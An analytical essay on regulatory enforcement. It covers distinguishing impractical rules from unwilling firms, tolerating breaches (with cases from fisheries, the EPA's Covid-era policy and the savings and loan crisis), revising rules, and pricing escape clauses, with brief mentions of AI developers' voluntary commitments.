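Punishing a firm for breaking a bad rule can worsen its attitude to good ones. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) cite many observations by sociologists and others that managers become less committed to complying when they think the procedure is unfair. Punishment can also provoke defiance. Writing about crime in general, John Braithwaite (2018) argues that defiance outweighs the deterrent effect on the punished offender in most conditions. Bardach and Kagan warned that resentful firms organize and share methods of legal resistance and counterattack.

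Excusing an unwilling firm leaves the public exposed to the harm the rule was meant to prevent and gives the firm an advantage over rivals that paid to comply. Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, attack the argument that companies need different regulation from other lawbreakers because they are political citizens who sometimes err. If they are right, officials who see companies this way will excuse too much.

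An official who demands more proof that a commitment is impractical will excuse fewer unwilling firms but punish more firms whose commitments really are impractical. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

A firm's claim that a commitment is impractical is weak evidence, because nearly every firm gains by making it. Suppose obeying a rule would cost a firm $4 million and preparing a plea costs $100,000. If the firm loses nothing else when the agency refuses, the plea is worth making whenever it has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of success. An agency can discourage weak pleas by making them costly, but it must then decide who bears the cost. Managers may also be sincere but wrong. Kagan and Scholz noted that people who break a rule for money may later convince themselves that the rule was unreasonable.

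### Five tests

Explanations offered after a breach are unreliable, so it helps to look at what the firm did beforehand, starting with whether it asked for a change. Many agencies can lawfully grant relief. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) uses its title for decisions that lift or limit a legal obligation, such as waivers, exemptions and exceptions. Asking draws attention to the firm, and a refusal would make it hard to claim later that it thought the breach was acceptable, so a firm planning to break the rule quietly has good reason not to ask. A specific request with cost figures and test results is better evidence that the commitment is impractical than a general complaint about red tape.

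Failing to ask for an exemption is weaker evidence that a firm was unwilling to comply if it had no real chance to ask. A skipper who finds cod in his net cannot apply for an exemption before the fish die. Small firms may not know that exemptions exist, and Baldwin and Black found areas of British regulation where several bodies shared responsibility, so a firm could be unsure whom to ask. Large firms can ask routinely, and Coglianese and his co-authors warn that too much discretion to grant relief can give business undue influence over the law. If a firm wrote the commitment itself, as AI developers do, the equivalent question is whether it announced a change before departing from the old text.

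A firm can also report a breach before anyone else finds it. The more likely the breach was to stay hidden, the stronger the report is as evidence of good faith. Inspectors checked so few English landings that a skipper who reported his own over-quota fish gave up a good chance of escaping any penalty, whereas a company that confesses a week after an employee has gone to a newspaper gives up very little. An agency that promises to waive penalties for firms that confess will receive more reports, but each will be weaker evidence of good faith. Disclosure also shows more about the firm's honesty than about whether the rule is practical, since a badly organized firm may honestly report a breach that it could have avoided.

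An official can find out more about the rule by comparing similar firms. Kagan and Scholz learned of three large oil refineries in one Californian county that inspectors visited almost every day. Enforcement officials said the refineries had sharply different violation rates and ranged from cooperative to resistant in their dealings with the agency. When firms in the same business and place differ that much under the same rules, the worst performer can probably comply too. That firm may still face higher costs, for example because its plant is older, so the official should ask what explains the difference.

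If most firms break a rule, it is harder to tell whether the rule is impractical or the whole industry has fallen into bad habits. Ayres and Braithwaite report 1986 survey data showing that nursing homes in Nevada physically restrained 77 per cent of their residents. An administrator there could have cited other Nevada homes as proof that a home cannot run without restraints. Yet some homes elsewhere in the United States and in Australia refused to restrain anyone, although restraints reduce the staff hours a home needs. Comparing homes across several states would have shown that the administrator's argument was weak, as long as the comparison allowed for differences in funding and in how frail the residents were.

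Compliance records can also mislead, since some firms falsify them. Firms' beliefs about their rivals are no better evidence. Kagan and Scholz cite a study of the American liquor trade in which most firms believed their competitors generally ignored the law.

An official should also find out how much the firm spent in response to the commitment, and on what. Spending on engineers, equipment and trials is evidence that it tried to comply, while spending on lawyers, as the Californian firm did to fight the scrubber rule, may be evidence that it did not. The official can also look for the stages in Parker's account of how companies learn to regulate themselves. A company first commits itself to responding, then acquires specialized skills, and then builds the purpose of the rule into its ordinary work. A firm that claims years of effort but never hired anyone who understood the problem has not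 reached the second stage.

A regulator can also look at what the firm protected when money ran short. One manager told Ayres and Braithwaite's researchers that he advised his directors of nursing to list their priorities as "Must do. Should do. Could do. Won't do." and to work down the list until the money ran out. If a nursing home gives the best care it can afford and still falls short, its spending will show that it had little left to cut. Other homes meet a minimum standard of care and then maximize profit. If one of these breached the legal standard while its owners did well, it has a weaker claim that the standard was impractical. Effort does not prove that a rule is impractical, though, because a badly organized firm can spend a lot without results.

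Finally, the official can ask whether the firm offered a substitute that protects people as well as the rule does. A firm that offers one accepts the rule's purpose and disputes only the means. Kagan and Scholz say that the US workplace safety agency often demanded expensive redesign of machinery when respirators and ear plugs would have given workers roughly equal protection. They also heard repeatedly that workers declined to use protective equipment because it was inconvenient, which was one reason the agency preferred to change the machines. The firm should therefore show that its substitute works in use, since one that matches the rule in a laboratory can fall short on a factory floor. If the firm has no equivalent, it can still reduce the activity that causes the harm until it finds one.

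### An invented case

The value of these tests depends on how differently the two kinds of firm behave. Suppose an agency has found 100 breaches, 40 caused by impractical rules and 60 by unwilling firms. Real breaches can have both causes, or neither if the firm is badly organized. Of the firms facing an impractical rule, 60 per cent ask for a change before the breach, compared with 15 per cent of the unwilling firms.

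| | Impractical rule | Unwilling firm | Total | Chance that the rule is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 24 | 9 | 33 | about 73% |
| Did not ask | 16 | 51 | 67 | about 24% |
| All breaches | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

The official would put the chance that the rule is at fault at 40 per cent before checking for a request. A request raises it to 24 out of 33, or about 73 per cent, and the lack of one lowers it to 16 out of 67, or about 24 per cent. Out of every 100 firms, an official who excused all those that had asked and punished the rest would excuse nine unwilling firms and punish 16 for bad rules.

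The official's decision should also depend on how harmful each mistake would be. If the firm asked first, punishing it is better only if wrongly excusing a firm does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as wrongly punishing one. If the firm did not ask, punishing it is better unless wrongly punishing a firm does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as wrongly excusing one. A breach that could kill people may therefore justify punishment even if the firm asked first, although the agency should also examine the rule.

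The result is sensitive to the assumed share of breaches caused by impractical rules. If that share were only 10 per cent, six firms facing such rules and 13 or 14 unwilling firms would have asked first, and a request would raise the chance that the rule was at fault to only 31 per cent. An official can roughly estimate the share from how many comparable firms comply.

Combining tests helps if they provide separate evidence. Suppose half of the firms facing impractical rules and a tenth of unwilling firms offer a good substitute, whether or not they asked first. Of the 33 firms that asked first, 12 with an impractical rule and about one unwilling firm would also offer a substitute, so the chance that the rule is at fault rises from 73 per cent for firms that only asked first to 93 per cent for firms that did both. But it stays at 73 per cent if the unwilling firms that ask first are the ones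 with clever advisers and half of them also offer a substitute.

Unwilling firms will also learn that asking first earns leniency. If the share of them that asks rises from 15 to 30 per cent, a request raises the chance that the rule is impractical to only 57 per cent. If the share reaches 60 per cent, the same as for firms facing impractical rules, 24 of the 60 firms that ask will have an impractical rule, as will 16 of the 40 that do not. Both proportions are 40 per cent, the official's starting estimate, so the official learns nothing from whether a firm asked. If unwilling firms asked more often than the others, a request would count slightly against the firm.

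Asking is probably the easiest of the five tests to fake, because a firm only has to write a letter. Spending on compliance is harder to fake, since the firm gives up part of the money it hoped to save. A single firm also has little influence over whether its rivals comply, although a trade association might persuade its members to claim together that a rule is unworkable. An agency that relies on these tests therefore needs to check periodically whether the firms that pass them faced impractical rules.

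### Matching the response to the cause

The table assumes that an official has already used the tests to judge the cause. Some causes need more than one response. An agency may need to tolerate a breach while it revises the rule, or punish a firm for lying about a rule that the agency should also change.

| Cause of the breach | Evidence that points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The firm calculates that the breach pays | Comparable firms comply; the firm hid the breach and spent little on trying | Punish, heavily enough to remove the gain |
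| The firm disagrees with a rule that is worth its cost | It objected openly, but comparable firms comply and it offers no equal substitute | Explain the rule, then punish if the firm persists |
| The firm is badly organized | It disclosed the breach and spent money to little effect; comparable firms comply | Tolerate briefly while it gets help, then punish if it does not improve |
| The rule is unreasonable at one site | Most firms comply, but this one has unusual conditions and an equal substitute | Revise by granting an exemption |
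| The rule is unreasonable in general | Many firms asked for a change, and even those that comply pay more than the benefit is worth | Revise the rule for everyone |
| Nobody can comply with present means | Serious efforts have failed across the industry | Tolerate openly for a fixed period, or revise if no solution is in sight |
| The rule is costly only because rivals escape it | The firm could comply if its rivals did | Revise to bind the rivals, and punish meanwhile if the firm's own restraint would make a difference |
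| The rule is impractical and the firm also deceived the agency | Other firms struggle too, but this one falsified its records | Revise the rule and punish the deception |

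## Tolerating the breach

An official who tolerates a breach still has to decide how openly and for how long. Rivals, neighbors and new firms act on what they believe the rule is, and they may know only the written version.

### Silent, published and conditional tolerance

Silent non-enforcement leaves a rule in place without telling anyone that breaking it has no consequences. Examples include the English port inspectors who did not record minor transgressions and the Californian officials who would discuss the scrubber agreement only by telephone. An agency can also do it through instructions to its staff. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, the American legal scholar Colin Diver (1983) distinguishes an agency's public rules from the internal rules it gives its enforcers, and notes that the two sometimes conflict. He cites the US Federal Trade Commission, which played down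 prosecutions under a law against price discrimination that remained in force.

When an agency publishes a policy of not penalizing certain breaches, any firm the policy covers can rely on it, and critics can read it and object. The rule still exists, however, so a court or another agency may enforce it.

Regulators can give a named firm or a defined group temporary relief that ends on a set date or when the firm breaks the conditions. Examining each request takes time, but officials learn who is in breach and why. The European Union similarly limited its leniency towards signatories of its AI code to the code's first year.

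### Rules drawn too wide

Overlooking a breach can be sensible when the rule forbids more than it needs to. Diver explains why a competent rule-maker might write such a rule. He assesses rules by their transparency (whether the words have a settled meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them without much effort), and congruence (whether obeying them produces the result the rule-maker wanted).

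His main example is a US aviation rule of 1959 that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting a commercial airliner. The rule was clear and easy to apply, but it grounded many pilots who could have flown safely. Improving a rule in one respect tends to make it worse in another. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" would be closer to the rule's purpose, but people would argue over every case. Tables combining age, blood pressure, eyesight and flying hours might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use.

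Diver expects clear rules to be especially useful where offenses are easy to conceal, as with overfishing. He also thinks internal rules can be less rigid than public ones, because enforcement staff share training and work under supervision. He does not conclude that officials should overlook harmless breaches, but his argument lends some support to that approach. The public would get a clear rule, and trained inspectors would make allowances at the sites where, as Bardach and Kagan described, the rule makes no sense.

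Suppose a rule requires 1,000 workshops to install ventilation at $10,000 each, and 50 of them do not need it. Strict enforcement wastes $500,000. If inspectors can use their judgment, they might excuse those 50 but also wrongly excuse five dangerous workshops, each of which causes a net loss of $40,000 through injuries. These mistakes cost $200,000, so discretion saves $300,000. If inspectors wrongly excused 13 dangerous workshops, discretion would cost more than strict enforcement.

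That saving assumes the 50 workshops know they will be excused. If 30 of them read the rule and install the equipment before an inspector visits, they waste $300,000, and only the 20 that ignored the rule benefit. With the $200,000 for the inspectors' mistakes, the total is $500,000, the same as under strict enforcement.

Discretion also requires an inspector who can recognize a harmless breach, such as one by a workshop that uses hardly any solvent. The aviation agency refused every pilot's petition for exemption from its age-60 rule without a hearing. An expert panel had found no test that predicted loss of function well enough to replace age, so nobody could tell which pilots over 60 were about to fall ill at the controls. Diver thought keeping the rule was justified, although training a new pilot cost an estimated $250,000 and between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were reaching 60 each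 year.

### The costs of looking away

The 30 workshops that bought useless equipment relied on a written rule that the agency was not enforcing. Firms that deal with inspectors every month, or hire former officials, find out sooner what the agency enforces. The agency's silence also lets officials start enforcing the dormant rule against a firm they dislike, a power that nobody granted them.

Firms that comply lose out to rivals that do not, and some will stop complying when they find out. The enforcer also stops learning how many firms break the rule. If 400 of 1,000 firms break it and inspectors record ten breaches, a minister reading the records would think that 99 per cent of firms comply and see no reason to amend the rule. Baldwin and Black describe the same problem in English fisheries.

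Breaches can also come to seem normal. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. Gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, judged that enough margin remained and accepted the risk. When erosion recurred and the shuttles kept returning safely, they accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the procedures for accepting risk, under which they had gradually accepted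 too much, and did not knowingly break safety rules to keep to the schedule. An inspector who overlooks a breach and sees no harm follow can likewise mistake good luck for evidence of safety.

### The EPA's pandemic policy

On 20 March 2020, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, asked President Trump to relax non-essential environmental duties during the Covid-19 pandemic. Six days later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a temporary enforcement policy, backdated to 13 March. In *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program*, the agency's head of enforcement, Susan Parker Bodine (2020), wrote that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, training or reporting if it agreed that Covid-19 was the cause. Facilities had to make every effort to comply, document the breach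 and its cause, and return to compliance as soon as possible. Once the policy ended, they would not usually have to make up missed monitoring that fell due more often than every three months.

Bodine was stricter about breaches that could hurt people directly. If a facility's pollution controls failed, she asked it to report quickly what it had released, and she expected drinking water systems to keep sampling. The policy did not cover criminal violations or relieve anyone of duties concerning accidental releases. She offered essential infrastructure short-term relief, decided case by case, with conditions to protect the public. States could take a different approach.

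The policy had two weaknesses. It set no end date and promised only seven days' notice before it ended, and The Columbian's *EPA's pandemic policy on relaxed reporting ends Aug. 31* reports that critics complained about this. It also let some facilities keep their explanations in their own files until the agency asked for them, so neighbors might not find out that a plant had stopped testing. Environmental groups wanted companies to give written notice when they relied on the policy, and sued when the EPA did not respond. After that suit and another by a group of states, the agency announced in June that it would phase the policy out. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* (2020) reports that a judge ruled in July that the environmental groups had not shown the harm needed to bring the case. The policy ended on 31 August.

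Few firms used the policy formally. In *More Permission to Pollute* (2020), Nost, Breseman and colleagues examined the EPA's database for March and April 2020. Only 325 facilities told the agency that Covid-19 had stopped them from submitting water pollution reports, while 16,550 filed late or not at all. About 98 per cent of the facilities with late or missing reports therefore did not cite Covid-19, either because they failed to disclose its effect or because they were breaking the rule for other reasons. The second explanation has some support, because late and missing reports were common before the pandemic, and the total for those two months was only the fourth highest in 20 years.

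The same researchers, who belong to a network critical of the agency, found that facilities conducted about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40 per cent. Reported breaches of water pollution limits fell by about 20 per cent, from 25,000 to 20,000. Some plants had slowed down or closed, but the EPA learns of most such breaches from the facilities' own measurements, so nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to missing measurements. A missed test looks like a minor breach because it releases no pollution, but it can hide a serious one.

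Official monitoring declined less. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) reports a small national fall, with wide variation between states. Indiana's monitoring dropped by 28 per cent, according to the public broadcaster WFYI (2021). The state's inspectors made no in-person evaluations of industrial plants in April, when a stay-at-home order was in force, or in May after it ended.

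### Did pollution rise?

In *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, Persico and Johnson (2020) tried to measure the policy's effect on air pollution. They compared 650 US counties that had six or more sites in the Toxic Release Inventory, a register of facilities that release toxic chemicals, with 1,456 counties that had fewer. All the counties had at least one site that polluted the air. Their method, difference in differences, compares changes rather than levels. For example, if fine-particle pollution rose by 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in the industrial counties and fell by 0.3 in the others, the estimated effect would be an increase of 0.8. The method assumes that pollution would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy.

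The actual estimate was 0.82 micrograms. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021), put the increase at 11.8 per cent and associated it with 53 per cent more Covid-19 cases and 10.6 per cent more deaths. The draft had reported that a single extra microgram nearly doubled the daily death rate. Such a large revision suggests that the estimates for deaths depend heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis.

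The finding on pollution is firmer, but its cause is uncertain. Peer reviewers at the first journal objected that sick workers, rather than lax enforcement, could have caused the increase. The researchers then dropped counties that had reported Covid-19 cases before the policy began and got similar results. But travel restrictions and missing contractors could also have disrupted plants in counties without cases. The industrial counties were much larger than the others, averaging about 359,000 people against 47,000, so lockdowns may have affected them differently, although the researchers controlled for stay-at-home orders and for how far people traveled. No similar gap opened in March of the previous three years, so a seasonal cause is unlikely, but something else specific to 2020 could still explain the increase.

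The draft's pollution data also stopped on 25 April, a month after the announcement, and air monitors are sparse. The data are by county, so they cannot show whether the plants that polluted more were the ones that skipped their tests. Persico found that the counties where pollution rose had more facilities that the EPA had already classed as high-priority violators, which fits her view that some firms took advantage of the policy. An EPA spokesperson told Grist that the research did not support the claim that the policy had increased pollution. The evidence makes the policy a plausible cause, but it does not rule out the pandemic itself.

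### Insolvent savings and loans

In the American savings and loan industry, the harm grew while regulators waited. Savings and loans, or thrifts, used federally insured deposits to make long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned, and the market value of their assets fell below what they owed. They could no longer meet the minimum requirement for capital, the amount by which assets exceed debts. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, lowered the minimum from 5 to 4 per cent in 1980 and to 3 per cent in 1982, and it relaxed the accounting rules so that weak thrifts could report more capital than they had. These changes formally revised the rule, but in effect they let insolvent thrifts stay open.

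The regulators had reasons to wait. Interest rates might fall, and when they did, some thrifts recovered. The insurance fund also could not afford to close the rest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *The S&L Crisis: A Chrono-Bibliography* estimates that paying off depositors at failed institutions would have cost about $25 billion in 1983, when the fund held about $6 billion.

Waiting was expensive because the owners of an insolvent thrift have little to lose. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. Closing it costs the insurance fund $5 million and leaves the owners with nothing. If it stays open, the owners can put the money into a risky venture that is equally likely to leave the assets worth $110 million or $70 million. The venture loses $5 million on average, but the owners like it because it gives them an even chance of keeping $10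 million. The fund has an even chance of losing $30 million, so its expected loss rises from $5 million to $15 million. Insolvent thrifts also offered high interest rates to attract deposits, which raised costs for their solvent competitors.

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the final bill at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Leniency caused part of the growth from $25 billion, but fraud and a collapse in Texas property prices also contributed, and some thrifts that failed later had been solvent in 1983. A 1991 Congressional Budget Office memorandum estimated the cost of delay in closing failed thrifts at about $66 billion in 1990 dollars.

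Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which replaced much of the regulators' discretion with steps they must take as a bank's or thrift's capital falls, a system known as prompt corrective action. The table simplifies the original thresholds, which also used other ratios.

| Category | Capital | What had to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% of assets, weighted by risk | The institution files a plan to restore its capital, limits its growth and stops paying dividends |
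| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% of assets, weighted by risk | The regulator also takes further steps, such as requiring it to sell shares or merge |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator generally closes it or takes control within 90 days |

These steps resemble an enforcement pyramid, except that the regulator escalates based on the bank's balance sheet rather than its managers' cooperation. The regulator can depart from the 90-day limit if it documents why another course would be better. Mandatory steps depend on a reliable trigger. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund after 2008, partly because a bank's capital tends to fall only after its other problems are well advanced.

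### When tolerance is defensible

An enforcer can justify tolerating a breach if the harm is minor and will stay minor while the enforcer waits. An insolvent thrift fails this test because its owners have reason to take bigger risks the longer it stays open. Missed pollution tests are harder to judge. A late annual report from a plant with a clean record does little damage, but a plant that has broken its limits for three years should not be allowed to stop measuring.

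The firm should disclose the breach to the enforcer, and the enforcer should publish its decision not to act. Rivals that are still paying to comply can then ask for the same relief, and neighbors can object. The EPA published its policy but did not require every firm relying on it to come forward, so it could not tell which of the 16,550 facilities had a good excuse. A short notice from each firm would have shown the EPA which duties were hardest to meet and which firms had simply stopped reporting. The enforcer also needs to record each breach it excuses, and why, so that later officials can see whether the excuses are getting weaker.

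Tolerance should have an end date, and the enforcer can estimate how long to allow the breach. If forcing a firm to obey an impractical rule would cost $400,000 and the breach does $20,000 of harm a month, waiting for a better rule costs less as long as the revision takes less than 20 months. The limit is shorter if the harm grows each month.

By the date the leniency ends, the enforcer should have decided whether to change the rule or enforce it. Officials may prefer to extend the leniency, since a decision will annoy either the firms or the people the rule protects. To make this less likely, enforcement can be set to resume automatically unless someone with the authority to revise the rule gives written reasons for changing it.

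## Revising the commitment

When a period of leniency ends, officials need to know whether the rule was achieving its purpose, and they cannot learn that from compliance records. Baldwin and Black criticize the enforcement pyramid for directing attention to compliance alone, and they offer a wider account of enforcement that also covers results.

### Five tasks

Baldwin and Black divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting harmful conduct, developing rules and tools to deal with it, enforcing them on the ground, assessing the results, and modifying the approach. They drew partly on fifty interviews in 2005 with staff of Defra, the UK's environment and food department, who worked in seven fields, including fisheries and illegal waste dumping.

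They define detection to include harm that breaks no rule. Under the old EU quotas, a crew that threw dead cod overboard was obeying the law, so an inspector who looked only for breaches would not have counted those fish.

To develop a response, regulators must obtain the powers they need. Baldwin and Black found more than forty enforcement tools in use in Britain, the United States and Australia, but few regulators had close to the full set. Defra officials had to lobby hard for the power to impose on-the-spot penalties on fly-tippers.

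The way officials enforce a rule also affects what they can learn about it. Defra prosecuted farmers under vague laws on cultivating previously uncultivated land. The litigation was acrimonious, and the department lost the cooperation of the National Farmers' Union. It became harder to advise farmers and, presumably, to learn from them which parts of the law made no sense.

An agency can assess four things: its inputs, such as inspections; whether its staff followed procedure; whether a program met its own goals; and whether the agency's wider aims are any closer. Most agencies rely on the first two because the figures are cheap and quick to collect. In fisheries, stock size is the obvious outcome to measure, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Defra instead used the probability that inspectors would check a vessel, which it called "probably the best readily obtainable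 measure of effectiveness". A rise in that figure would have shown that inspectors were busier, but it would not have measured any change in the stocks.

Baldwin and Black suggest shortcuts, such as measuring pesticide residues in water instead of observing every farmer who sprays. They are more cautious about risk scores, which are easy to compare from year to year but which officials can manipulate. No measure helps much if the agency has not decided what it wants. Whether a quota that protects fish at the expense of jobs has succeeded depends on which the government cares about more, and the fisheries enforcers had no clear priorities.

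Black's earlier work distinguishes shallow modifications, which adjust a rule's settings, from deeper ones, which switch to a different instrument or abandon the whole approach. In fisheries, these three changes might mean raising a quota, limiting catches instead of landings, and letting fishermen trade quota as property. Baldwin and Black examine the last of these, tradable quotas. Officials in New Zealand and Iceland, which have them, reported that fishermen became more willing to inform on people who cheated. However, inspectors would need new powers to check that permits were valid, and the market might lock the government into a particular level of fishing, so one revision can make the next harder.

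Defra's staff described several obstacles to changing rules. Many thought new legislation politically unrealistic, and European directives limited what they could change about cattle identification. Policymakers tended to move on to new problems once they had designed a rule. Field inspectors and their managers wanted to rethink their methods but had little chance to, and staff who could see a rule failing often could not change it.

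Baldwin and Black acknowledge that their framework gives regulators a daunting amount of work and does not tell them which approach to prefer. They illustrate it with fisheries but do not test whether agencies that follow it do better. Their argument for assessment doesn't depend on such a test, because an agency that never measures results cannot know whether to keep the rule.

### When the firm writes the rule

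Under enforced self-regulation, firms write their own rules for an agency to approve, which brings the people who see a rule failing closer to the people who can change it. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that the agency should hear from citizens' groups and other interested parties before deciding, and send the rules back if they were too weak. Breaking an approved rule would be an offense. A firm that wanted to change a rule would presumably submit a new draft through the same process.

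The legislature would set a minimum standard to keep out weak drafts. Braithwaite's example is coal mining, where American miners were three times more likely than British ones to die at work. Congress could forbid the agency to approve a company's rules unless they were expected to make mines safer than the existing mining law did. It could also tell the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year, which would give everyone an outcome to measure.

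Because a rule that looks strict on paper can be weak in practice, Braithwaite would require each large company to set up an independent group of internal inspectors. Government inspectors would audit the group, paying particular attention to how many violators the company had disciplined and how severely. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to report this to the agency or face criminal liability. These reports would also help the agency find impractical rules. Managers who overrule their inspectors about the same rule year after year are either unwilling or unable to obey it, and the agency could then investigate which.

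Internal inspectors are well placed to know the answer. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Braithwaite took this example from a research program that interviewed more than 200 executives, often in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily check how typical it was.

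Separate rules for each firm also avoid a problem with uniform ones. Braithwaite cites the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a standard can make overall performance worse because more firms decide to risk the penalty. Suppose 100 factories each emit ten tons of a pollutant. If 95 of them comply with a limit of six tons, emissions fall by 380 tons, but if only 50 comply with a limit of three tons, emissions fall by 350. An agency that approved rules firm by firm could require three tons from the factories that can afford it and six from the others.

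Letting outside parties take part can slow approval. Braithwaite notes that in 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve construction of a nuclear power plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full rights to intervene. In the earlier example of tolerance, waiting for a better rule was worthwhile for only 20 months. An agency that wants public comment on revisions may therefore need to set a deadline for it.

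The agency must also understand what it is approving. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a related arrangement for advanced AI. Governments would at first set mostly high-level principles, such as requiring systems to be safe and secure, and regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers met them. The details could then change as knowledge improved while the principle stayed in force. The paper assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, but also that they have limited expertise and access to information. A regulator short of both would struggle to tell an improved rule from a weaker one, which is why the paper recommends that governments urgently build that capacity.

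### Oil from tankers

International rules on oil pollution make it possible to compare two ways of writing the same commitment. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) describes the problem the rules addressed. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash the others with seawater. Oil clinging to the tanks mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next port. Only about 0.4 per cent of the cargo clung to the tanks, but that came to 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker and at least a million tons a year for all tankers.

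Oil companies considered governments' earlier rules on these discharges impossible to obey. The companies helped design the replacement, a set of limits in the international convention on pollution from ships (MARPOL). Within 50 miles of a coast and in specially protected areas, a tanker could discharge only water that left no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere it could release up to 60 liters of oil a mile. Its total discharge on a voyage in ballast could not exceed one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a ship carrying 100,000 tons, that was less than seven of the 400 tons of oil that clung to its tanks, so full compliance would have ended nearly all of this pollution.

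Violators were hard to catch. Aircraft or naval patrols had to find a ship while it was discharging, and if it had exceeded 60 liters a mile in the open ocean, only the courts of the country where it was registered could prosecute. The limit on total discharge was easier to check, because inspectors at the loading port could assume that a tanker arriving with clean tanks had dumped its oil. But loading ports are in oil-exporting countries, whose governments may have had little wish to prosecute their customers' ships.

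MARPOL also required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so the water doesn't mix with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both. An inspector in any port could check for the equipment, and the port state could detain a ship that lacked it.

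Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules because of their cost. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage. That saving helps explain why oil companies, which owned the cargoes, liked the discharge limits. Independent shipowners carrying someone else's oil had less reason to save it. The shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which would have cost even more.

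Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. Both gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference to how governments designed them. Breaches of the equipment rules were easier to see, the sanctions were severe and credible, and governments could rely on existing inspection systems. The equipment rules also prevented most violations, whereas the discharge limits relied on the threat of punishing captains afterwards.

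The comparison measures whether ships had the equipment, not how much oil reached the sea. For segregated ballast tanks, the first is a good indication of the second, because captains who have them have little reason to put water in the cargo tanks except in severe weather. With crude oil washing, the amount discharged depends more on the crew.

The limits on oil discharges were the cheaper rule, had the industry's support, and would have removed almost all the pollution if captains had obeyed them. But an official choosing between drafts would also have needed to ask how anyone would know whether a ship had complied. The EU's landing obligation is similarly hard to check, because it governs what crews throw overboard when nobody is watching.

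The industry would not have proposed the successful revision of the tanker rules. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, partly attributes the history of these rules to a shift in leadership from Britain, which had moderate power and a fairly mild commitment to environmental protection, to the United States, which had much more of both. When an unverifiable commitment suits the parties it binds, someone else may have to press for a better one.

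### A price for leaving

Revising a rule changes it for every firm, whereas an escape clause releases one party, often temporarily, and leaves the others bound. The American political scientist Susanne Lohmann analyzed escape clauses in 1992 using the example of central banks. If a government can overrule its bank without penalty, it will do so whenever low interest rates are popular, but if it can never overrule the bank, it has no remedy in a crisis. Lohmann showed that the government does best when overruling the bank carries a penalty that is not prohibitive. The bank then acts independently in ordinary times and gives way in extreme ones.

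B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade agreements in 2001. A government that signs one does not know which of its industries will later demand protection. If it can suspend its promises for free, it will do so whenever an industry complains, but if it can never suspend them, it may break the agreement outright or refuse to sign. A clause that lets it suspend a promise at a price, such as compensating its trading partners, helps it get through a bad period and then return to the agreement. Paying also shows the partners that the government intends to keep its other promises.

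The earlier numerical game shows how high the price of release should be. In that game, obeying a rule costs three firms 2, 6 and 20 a period, and the public gains 8 each time a firm obeys. Suppose the agency now offers to release any firm that pays 8 a period. Over time, as before, obeying costs a firm ten times its per-period cost, release costs 80, and silently breaking the rule costs nine times the penalty.

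| Cost of obeying, per period | Total cost of obeying | Total cost of paying to leave | What the firm does if the penalty is 5 (total 45) | What the firm does if the penalty is 8.9 (total 80.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 80 | Obeys | Obeys |
| 6 | 60 | 80 | Breaks the rule silently | Obeys |
| 20 | 200 | 80 | Breaks the rule silently | Pays to leave |

With a penalty of 5, no firm pays to leave, because breaking the rule is cheaper. Leaving becomes the better choice once the penalty reaches about 8.9, the point at which nine times the penalty equals 80. The agency no longer needs the penalty of 22.2 required to make the third firm obey.

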